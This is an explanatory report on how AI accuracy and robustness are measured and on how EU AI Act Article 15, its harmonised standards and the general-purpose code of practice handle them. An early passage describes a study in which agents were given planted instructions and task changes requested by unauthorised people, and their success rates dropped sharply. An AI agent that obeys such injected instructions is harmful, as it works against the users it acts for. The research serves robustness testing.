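Tests from the autumn of 2026 cover stronger models than the Princeton study did, and the gap has narrowed on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model tried each variant four times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 attempts right in only 85.8% of groups.

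If a model with 97% accuracy failed at random, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The failures must therefore cluster on particular questions, which makes these models more like the steady agent than the erratic one. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers across all the models involved visual perception, so a buyer would know to check that first.

The benchmark probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the questions correctly, which is lower than the best models' score on a single try, but no volunteer was asked the same question repeatedly.

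Agents do much worse in less orderly surroundings. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added everyday hazards to 618 tasks in simulated apps, such as a request from someone other than the user to change the task, or a tool error that leaves it unclear whether the payment went through. With all the hazards present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 96.6% to 56.0%.

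Dividing Fable's figures the way the Princeton team does gives a robustness of 0.58, while no agent in the Princeton tracker scores below 0.84. The Princeton team deliberately left out attacks and tested only natural variation and accidental faults. Lia and Dipta included planted instructions, and for the stronger models the most damaging hazard was a request from someone with no authority to change the task. An office that wants a "robust" agent has to specify which of these conditions it means, because the vendor's figure depends on them.

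Retrying helps an erratic agent, but it did little against these hazards. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 93% of the clean tasks on its first try. With the hazards added, it succeeded on only 44%, even when Lia and Dipta counted the best of four attempts.

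## What does EU law mean by accuracy and robustness?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act has to cover every high-risk system, whether it sorts job applications or forms part of a medical device, so it can't set specific test conditions the way an office can in a contract. Its five short paragraphs require accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act defines neither accuracy nor robustness. The 2026 amendments postponed the article's application without changing its wording.

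### The five paragraphs of Article 15

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of all three properties. Systems must also "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (European Commission's edition). Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act doesn't define "lifecycle" or "consistently" either. A lifecycle might cover only the years a system is in use, or everything from its first design to its retirement.

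Nolte and colleagues suggest that "consistent" could mean low variance, so that a metric such as accuracy changes little from one period to the next. By that definition, the erratic agent from the previous section is consistent, because it completes about 70% of its tasks every month. A lawyer could also argue that consistency means getting the same result on the same case, which the erratic agent often fails to do. Some variation is unavoidable, and the acceptable amount depends on the context, so the researchers want standards and Commission guidelines to settle the question.

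Under paragraph 2, the Commission must work with organisations such as metrology authorities, the public bodies responsible for measurement, to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The paragraph sets no deadline and doesn't oblige providers to use the resulting benchmarks.

Under paragraph 3, providers must declare accuracy levels and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. Nolte and colleagues infer from this wording that accuracy is a goal that several metrics can measure, and that the provider picks the metric. From the declaration, a buyer can at least see which metric was used. The vendor of System A, the fraud software that never flags anything, could satisfy paragraph 3 by declaring 99% statistical accuracy, but would still have to defend that level as appropriate under paragraph 1.

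Paragraph 4 covers robustness. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which the system's own output distorts what it learns next. For example, if fraud software learns only from files that caseworkers investigated, and they investigate only the files it flagged, the frauds it missed never enter its training data.

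Paragraph 5 covers attacks by outsiders, such as tampering with the training data or feeding the system inputs designed to make it fail. Machine learning researchers usually call resistance to such inputs "adversarial robustness", but the Act treats it as part of cybersecurity. Lia and Dipta's hazards included both faults and planted instructions, so Claude Fable 5.1's robustness of 0.58 on that test reflects both. A provider that left out the attacks could report a higher robustness figure and still follow the structure of Article 15.

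Nolte and colleagues trace this division to the drafting history. The 2019 ethics guidelines behind the Act counted resistance to attack as part of "technical robustness", and the Commission's 2021 draft moved it to cybersecurity. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not strictly binding, still uses the older meaning. The division also fits badly with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which covers both accidental and deliberate threats, even though a certificate under that law can count as proof of cybersecurity under the AI Act.

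The required level also differs between paragraphs. For robustness, systems must be "as resilient as possible", but against attacks they must only be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues think the stricter duty may make sense because providers have more control over their own faults than over attackers. For robustness, they take "appropriate" to mean "as resilient as possible". But this does not require perfection, because Article 9, on risk management, allows providers to balance the requirements against each other and leave an acceptable amount of risk.

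### The Commission's definition of accuracy

The European Commission defines accuracy in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks CEN and CENELEC to write the harmonised standards for high-risk systems. In these standards, accuracy means a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The Commission warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", the share of all outputs that are correct, which it describes as one of several possible metrics.

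Almost any metric in the earlier sections could measure accuracy in this sense. For fraud software, it could be recall, precision or the false positive rate. For a chatbot, it could be the share of right answers, the hallucination rate or the net score, and for an agent, the average success rate or pass^5. System B's "accuracy" could therefore truthfully be reported as 95.9%, 90% or 18.4%.

Under the request, the standards must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" accuracy metrics and levels, and to validate that these are effective, in light of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The company that sells the system therefore initially chooses both the metric and the level. CEN and CENELEC may also fix metrics for particular kinds of system "where justified". The request is addressed to those two bodies, so it affects providers only through the standards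 that CEN and CENELEC write.

For robustness, the request contains no definition. It only instructs the standards bodies to cover everything in paragraph 4.

The choice of accuracy metric also affects robustness results, because testers often measure robustness by comparing accuracy under normal and changed conditions. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some accuracy metrics than under others. Suppose the grants agency redesigns its application form, and System B now catches only 45 of the 100 frauds while still flagging 400 of the 9,900 honest applicants.

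| | Old form | New form | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | 95.9% | 95.45% | 0.995 |
| Recall | 90% | 45% | 0.50 |
| Precision | 18.4% | 10.1% | 0.55 |

A vendor that had chosen statistical accuracy as its metric could report almost perfect robustness even though the software now misses more than half the frauds. If the new form also reduced false alarms from 400 to 300, statistical accuracy would rise to 96.45%, and the software would appear to have improved.

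### What limits the provider's choice

Under Article 8 of the Act, providers must meet the requirements in a way that takes account of the system's intended purpose. The provider defines that purpose, but it also has to market the product for it. A company that markets System A for detecting fraud would therefore struggle to defend a metric on which a system that detects no fraud scores 99%.

Annex IV of the Act also requires the technical documentation to state the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends it to be used, as well as its overall accuracy. An overall figure can hide large differences between groups. System B wrongly flagged 400 of 9,900 honest applicants, or 4%. If 900 of those applicants were born abroad and the software wrongly flagged 216 of them, their false alarm rate would be 24%, against 2% for everyone else.

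Article 9, on risk management, also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. A provider may not run the test first and then declare the metric that gives the best result. Detecting this would require dated records, which the provider keeps.

Providers must also take account of the state of the art. According to the Commission's request, this means what the field accepts as good practice at a given time, which does not necessarily include the latest research. A provider would struggle to defend using statistical accuracy as the only metric for a rare condition, since the standard textbooks warn against it. But it could probably ignore the Princeton team's reliability metrics, which date from 2026 and which the researchers call preliminary.

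Finally, market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products on sale, can challenge the result. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office takes on this work for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can demand documents, inspect premises, order access to the system, bring in outside experts and impose fines. National authorities supervise most other systems. For example, the AI Office would supervise a hiring assistant from a company that also makes the underlying model, while a national authority would supervise one from a firm that licenses someone else's model.

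An authority with access to the system could run its own test with its own metric. But it acts mostly after the sale, and it would have to show that a level of accuracy or robustness was not "appropriate" when the law gives no number to compare it with. If the provider had followed a listed standard, the authority would also bear the burden of proof.

### When an outsider has to check

Providers assess most systems on the high-risk list themselves, through a procedure called internal control, so nobody outside the company has to check the metric before the system goes on sale.

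Providers of biometric systems may use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, according to VDE, a German electrical engineering association. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

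For AI in regulated products, the product's own assessment must cover the requirements of Article 15. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside check by a notified body if they have followed harmonised standards. Under the July 2026 amendment, manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI systems can do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. Without an accuracy standard, some manufacturers would therefore need a notified body when they otherwise would not.

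A passed assessment doesn't last forever. A substantial modification requires a new one, VDE notes, unless the provider planned and documented the change beforehand.

### What happens if the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC missed the request's deadline of 31 August 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, they had by then published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

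The Commission proposed starting the high-risk rules only after it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected that plan in favour of fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 15 will therefore apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, whether or not an accuracy standard exists.

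As a fallback, the Commission can write the technical detail itself in common specifications. Article 41, in the online edition published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, sets two conditions. First, the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed its deadline, ignored its terms or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must list no harmonised standard for the requirements in question, and none can be expected "within a reasonable period". The missed deadline appears to satisfy the first condition for accuracy. The second depends on how long a reasonable period is, which the Act doesn't specify.

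If both conditions hold, the Commission consults an advisory forum and adopts the specifications through a committee procedure. They carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard but put more pressure on providers who don't follow them, who must justify that their own solution is at least equivalent. In principle, the Commission could use this power to set a metric and a pass mark for products such as hiring software. It must repeal the specifications once a harmonised standard covering the same requirements is published in the Official Journal. A member state that finds the specifications inadequate can ask for changes.

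In July 2026, the EU cited delays in both the standards and the common specifications, the fallback for standards, as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

Some systems will remain exempt from Article 15 for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the starting date, it can keep selling that system under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A vendor that makes its first sale in November 2027 would not have to declare a metric under Article 15 for later copies. Under the Act's 2024 text, this exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

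### Is the wording too vague?

Nolte and colleagues' main criticism is that researchers who build accurate and robust models can't tell from Article 15 what the law requires of them. They add that the Act applies to whole systems, while most research tests only models. If System B's model catches 90% of frauds, but a scanner garbles one application in ten so badly that the model misses any fraud in it, the system catches only 81%. Nolte and colleagues therefore think that providers should assess each component and then combine the results.

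*Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an online guide for engineers, also notes the lack of clear definitions. It links paragraph 1 to the use of containers, which package software so that it runs in the same environment on every machine. Using containers is sensible engineering practice and arguably provides a form of consistency, but a model in a container can still consistently give wrong answers.

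One argument for open wording is that AI systems are used in very different ways. A false positive rate of 4% may be tolerable when a caseworker reads every flagged file. In a face recognition system that scans 100,000 railway passengers a day, the same rate would produce 4,000 false alarms. No single threshold suits both systems, and the right metric also differs. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that even standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system.

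Laws are also slow to change. The 2026 amendment was urgent, yet it took about eight months from proposal to publication. The AA-Omniscience benchmark, launched in 2025, had new questions and a new grading model by October 2026, so a benchmark named in the Act could have been out of date before the Act applied.

These arguments justify leaving numbers out of the Act, but not leaving the choice of metrics and thresholds unconstrained. JRC argues that standards should set explicit criteria for choosing metrics, thresholds and benchmarks, and require evidence that the chosen ones are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". It expects more specific standards for some technologies, such as computer vision and language processing. Nolte and colleagues also look to standards and Commission guidelines for the missing detail, but leave proposals for particular metrics and thresholds to future work.

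Much then depends on who checks that the provider's metric is appropriate. For biometric systems, it may be a notified body. Providers of hiring or benefits software check this themselves, and an authority may or may not review the file later. In its 2021 impact assessment, which Nolte and colleagues cite, the Commission accepted that companies have to make products that work even without the requirements, and justified the requirements as a way to make substandard companies improve. Those companies are the least likely to choose a demanding metric voluntarily.

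Other critics think the Act already asks too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to "overregulation and excessive demand on high-risk AI systems" and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". Both groups of critics can be right, because vague duties can be expensive to meet. The EU acknowledged in the amendment that delayed standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A company that doesn't know which metric will satisfy a regulator may pay for several tests and legal opinions, while a less careful competitor declares its best figure and does nothing more unless someone objects.

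## Who writes the technical standards behind the law?

A company that wants to know which metric will satisfy a regulator is waiting for two European standards, one on accuracy and one on robustness. As of early December 2026, both are registered projects without a published draft. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 to write AI standards, is writing them.

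CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), Danish Standards runs the committee's secretariat.

### Who sits in the committee, and who votes

Each country sends one delegation to a joint committee under CEN-CENELEC's internal rules (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), and the national bodies must make sure that all affected interests are heard. A company that wants a say usually joins a national body, pays the membership fee and asks for a place in the delegation. Experts draft the standards in five working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers rather than for a country. Working Group 4 is responsible for the accuracy and robustness standards.

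Some participants have no vote. The European Commission had seven officials registered as observers when it described its role to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. The officials explain the law and look for problems in the drafts, but don't write the drafts. Four organisations that the EU part-funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups can observe the committee and send experts to the working groups.

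Only the national bodies vote on whether a text becomes a European standard, and each has one vote. Under CEN's rules, at least 55% of the votes cast must be in favour (17 of 30, for example), and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. Abstentions don't count.

For standards the Commission has requested, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* adds a separate count of votes from "Blue-type" members, essentially the bodies from the EU and its closest partners. If the two counts disagree, the Blue-type count decides. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35% of that group's population, enough to block a standard that every other country supported.

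### From a draft to a legal presumption

A working group writes a draft, collects comments from its experts and settles their objections. The text then goes to public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone in a member country can do so through the national standards body without belonging to it, though some national deadlines fall before the European one. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation, which provides the secretariat for this newsletter about the committee's work.)

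The national bodies vote at the enquiry and usually again in a formal vote on the revised text. They can approve, disapprove or abstain. The aim is consensus, which CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. A standard can therefore pass with some votes against it.

Members can vote down a draft standard. The standard on quality management was the first of the AI Act standards to reach this stage, and its enquiry closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments. ETUC reported that the draft had missed the thresholds for both number of countries and population. The committee reworked the text, and the members had approved it by 10 July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

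CEN and CENELEC have also allowed a shorter route to publication. In October 2025 their technical boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. If a draft passes its enquiry, the committee can skip the formal vote and save the comments for the next edition. Suppose a draft lets vendors of fraud software declare statistical accuracy alone, and a consumer group objects during the enquiry. If the draft passes anyway and the committee skips the vote, vendors could rely on the weak rule until the next edition.

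The Commission also checks the text. It told the committee in November 2025 that it would assess every requested standard before the enquiry, and it must assess the finished standard before listing it in the Official Journal. Its checklist covers whether the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could repeat the tests. Those criteria are hard to reconcile with the Commission's own request, in which it told the standards bodies to let providers select their accuracy metrics. A standard could meet both demands by setting criteria for a suitable metric. After the listing, the European Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the listing.

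### What the international committee supplies

JTC 21 develops some documents with its international counterpart, SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and IEC run jointly. It can also adopt finished SC 42 standards as European ones. CEN has had a cooperation agreement with ISO since 1991, and CENELEC has had one with IEC since the same year. As of July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and JTC 21 had published 18, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

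An international standard does not automatically suit the AI Act. JTC 21 put SC 42's standard for AI management systems to a vote for adoption in Europe, but the Commission had already ruled that the standard couldn't support the Act's quality management rules because its concept of "risk" differs from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own standard for those rules.

Four documents from the two committees deal directly with measuring performance.

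| Document | What it covers | What it tells the tester | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Classification, regression, clustering and recommendation | How to calculate and report performance metrics | Registered draft in May |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Language systems | How to choose, carry out and interpret evaluation methods | In development in July |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness of neural networks | How to choose and apply statistical methods | Ballot until 27 April |
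| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | How to choose, carry out and interpret evaluation methods | Enquiry over by July, new vote to follow |

These standards offer methods and leave the choice to the user, with some rules on how to apply the method chosen. None is meant to set a pass mark. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 4213, which covers only classification, defines statistical accuracy, precision and recall, among other metrics. A vendor of fraud-detection software could follow it carefully and still choose which figure to advertise.

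ISO/IEC 23282 goes a little further, because its scope includes requirements on how testers implement the metrics it describes and on the technical resources they use. Two vendors who report the same metric for a chatbot should therefore have calculated it the same way. The standard also covers non-numerical methods, and it gives guidance on choosing among methods without making any one compulsory.

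The third part of ISO/IEC 24029 covers statistical tests of robustness. For example, a tester might make 1,000 random alterations to a scanned application form, such as smudges and tilts, and find that the system reads every version correctly. The tester could then say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate for such alterations is below about 0.3%. Someone still has to decide which alterations to try and whether 0.3% is low enough. The document also applies only to neural networks, so a vendor whose fraud software uses decision trees would need another method.

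*Bias baked in* (2025) is a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. In it, Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to prescribe a process instead of an outcome, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who also took part in the work, warned that a company could complete every step and still sell a harmful system.

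According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy standard will contain requirements and guidance for AI systems in general rather than for any one sector, so it can hardly name a single metric or score. It could still forbid plainly unsuitable choices or require vendors to report several metrics together.

### How accuracy and robustness ended up in Parts 4 and 5

JTC 21 first planned to answer five of the Commission's requests, on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, with a single "trustworthiness framework". StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for volunteers, described the committee as "urgently looking for experts" on accuracy and robustness.

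By late 2025 the committee had divided the framework in two. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. The enquiry on Part 2 was due to open on 11 February 2026. The working group settled the last objections at the end of January, finished its version, and was about to send it to the Commission for the check before the enquiry.

The enquiry on that version seems never to have opened. By July, the Luxembourg data sheet listed Part 1 on logging, Part 2 on transparency and Part 3 on human oversight, but no part on accuracy or robustness. Those two subjects returned as Parts 4 and 5, both with a starting date of 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* for Part 4 and its entry for Part 5.

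Despite the change, DIN still lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary below it is about transparency. The draft for sale is dated January 2027, and anyone who orders it for information on accuracy metrics will probably get the wrong document.

The registers don't include a reason for the split. The Commission may have prompted it, since a February 2025 review of all the drafts had found problems with their structure, their scope and the level of detail in their technical requirements. In late 2025 the Commission also returned the cybersecurity draft with a list of improvements, and the drafting team had to rewrite it. The working group had finished a text on accuracy and robustness in February 2026, but two new projects replaced it in August. The drafters can presumably reuse much of the old text.

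### What applies if the standards are late

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the two projects began. If the standards aren't finished by then, the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request, as it replaced its 2023 request in 2025.

Article 15 starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The quality management standard was published roughly eight or nine months after its enquiry opened. At that pace, the enquiry on the accuracy standard would have to open by about March 2027 for the standard to be published before December 2027, and the Commission would still have to review and list it.

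The shortcut could save some time, but European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission's October 2026 proposal aims to cut that to four. Raposo wrote that the postponement had only bought Brussels more time. There is still no public draft on accuracy.

If the standards aren't ready by December 2027, providers will have to meet Article 15 without the presumption of conformity. Each will choose its own metric and level, document its reasons and defend them if an authority asks.

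The Commission told the Ombudsman that it does not currently plan to write common specifications. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that it found inadequate. It promised guidelines as a stopgap, and its *AI Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national officials, set a target of publishing them well before December 2027. The guidelines would show what the Commission considers an appropriate metric, but unlike a listed standard, they would not shift the burden of proof onto the authorities.

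For later standards, the October 2026 proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, and let companies use interim results to support conformity. Parliament and the Council would have to agree on it first, so it may come too late for the accuracy standard.

### Is industry in the majority?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of who sits in JTC 21, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent. Even the Commission, which has access to the committee's online platform, sees only which national body appointed each expert.

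Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched online for people who described themselves as members. It found 143. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, which together made up 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM.

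The Commission has given two different accounts of the committee's makeup. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority, and called this a functional feature of such technical work. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

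The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If the 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list were counted as independents, companies would make up 38% of the members and everyone else 62%. Corporate Europe Observatory groups them with industry, partly because consultants don't have to disclose whose interests they are paid to represent.

The survey is also incomplete, as the newsletter acknowledged, because only 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered. If the other 49 all came from industry, a bare non-industry majority among those who answered would be less than two fifths of the committee. Neither count establishes who is in the majority, but a public list of affiliations would.

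Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions at a meeting, and all turned out to have the same line manager. Shrishak said that drafting often starts from an empty page, so companies that already have an internal policy can shape the draft from the start. These accounts come from a campaign group's interviews, and none of them describes a decision about an accuracy metric. But a vendor that already reports one metric has a reason to want a standard that permits it.

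JTC 21 has struggled to find people with technical expertise, and Commission officials told the November 2025 meeting that this shortage was largely responsible for the delays. The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems. CEN and CENELEC could still publish who employs each expert, which is a much smaller step.

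### What the trade unions say about taking part

In its slides for a January 2026 training event for committee officers, ETUC welcomed its automatic right to join any European technical committee but described the business model as "pay to play" (CEN-CENELEC, *Annex III Organizations*, 2026). A company recovers the cost of taking part by selling products that meet the standard, but a trade union has no such products to sell. ETUC has about 14 to 17 experts for all its standards work, which also covers subjects such as face masks and wind turbines. It has to ask whether it can afford a project that lasts several years.

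ETUC has no vote, so it would have to persuade the national bodies one by one, and it doesn't have 34 experts to send to them. It can attach a formal opinion to a draft for voters to see during the ballot, but the opinion doesn't affect the result. ETUC thinks this right has "limited teeth" and rarely uses it.

ETUC also pointed out that it has no automatic seat at ISO. This matters especially for accuracy and robustness, because SC 42 is responsible for three of the four measurement documents in the table above. Unions and consumer groups therefore have the weakest access to the committee that describes the metrics in most detail.

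These organisations do have some influence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group. EU grants for standards work of all kinds average €366,000 a year for ETUC and €1.37 million for ANEC, the consumer organisation. According to the Commission, these grants cover most of the costs of participating, but the organisations still struggle with the length of the process.

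In a letter attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC defended the process, writing that they had gone further than usual to inform the public through a dedicated website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. They have also called participation in JTC 21 the widest ever in European AI standardisation. Neither statement identifies the members, although a list of them had been requested.

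### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. The complaint was against the Commission because the Ombudsman oversees EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies.

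The Commission replied that it monitors the process closely and reviews the result, but has no power over the technical content as long as the standard follows the law. It also had no minutes or record of affiliations to release.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records the decision of 25 November 2026, which found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so.

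The Ombudsman's decision clears the Commission's conduct, but it does not establish that the committee is balanced or oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish anything. The review that the Ombudsman relied on has not yet happened for accuracy and robustness, because there is no finished standard to review.

### Who can read the standards?

CEN and CENELEC's national members sell standards, and copyright normally prevents anyone else from distributing them. On 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice limited this control, ruling that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had brought the case against the European Commission after it refused them access to several harmonised standards.

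The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but reads the ruling narrowly. It holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, because it gives no presumption of conformity until then. On this reading, drafts, minutes and experts' contributions fall outside the ruling. The Commission says it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

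Under this reading, people can demand to see the accuracy standard only once vendors can already rely on it. Before that, outsiders can see which metrics it allows during the public enquiry, through a national standards body and for a few months at most. A claimants' association that wants to object to a metric has to find out that the enquiry is open, get the draft and understand it in that time. The vendors' experts in Working Group 4 will have known the text since its first version.

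## What must developers of general-purpose models measure under the EU code of practice?

The EU has no accuracy standard for high-risk systems yet, but its rules for general-purpose models already apply. These models, such as large language models, can perform many tasks and be built into many products. A benefits office's chatbot might run on one from OpenAI or Google. If the chatbot invents a payment rate, the fault may lie in the model, so the office has reason to care which tests the developer ran and what the developer had to disclose.

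Developers can meet these rules by following a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers. The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers that are specific to the most advanced models and could spread across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The chapter's chairs expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, according to the opening statement of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

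### Who signed, and what signing does

Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the legal duties apply either way. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard for models appears. One that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The code gives developers less protection than a listed standard, which brings a presumption of conformity. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could still expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

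By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest of the code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the September list.

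### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models released earlier have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

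The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office may also run its own tests of a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the member states' representatives on the AI Board. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request far more access than a customer gets, including the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off the logs that would record the test.

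That last power would let the office choose its own metric and reuse a private test set, as long as the developer can't see the questions and train its next model on them. But a high hallucination rate would not in itself break any rule, because neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum.

The office also has limited capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the chapter's chairs had endorsed a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

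### The form has a field for energy but none for errors

The transparency chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which developers can use to document their models. The form has fields for the number of parameters, the computation used in training and the energy consumed, all to at least two significant figures. Developers also enter the size of their training, validation and test data. The form has no fields for test scores, accuracy, robustness or hallucination.

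The Act itself is less clear. Article 53 requires technical documentation to include "the results of its evaluation", with an exemption for open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The article refers to *Annex XI* for the minimum contents, but the section there for all developers doesn't mention evaluation results. Only the section on models with systemic risk does, and it also requires developers to describe their evaluation criteria and metrics. A developer of a model without systemic risk could therefore complete the whole form without reporting any scores. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the AI Office could still ask for the results under Article 53.

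The Commission may also adopt detailed rules on how to measure and calculate the items in the annex, so that authorities can compare and verify the figures. Article 53 specifically mentions computing resources and energy consumption. EU law has no equally explicit provision for a common method of measuring how often a model's answers are wrong.

Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can ask the developer for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its product. The developer must normally answer within 14 days, though it can withhold trade secrets. The company could ask, for example, what share of answers contradicted the source document in the developer's own tests. The chapter doesn't require the developer to run such a test if it hasn't already.

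### Hallucination as a source of systemic risk

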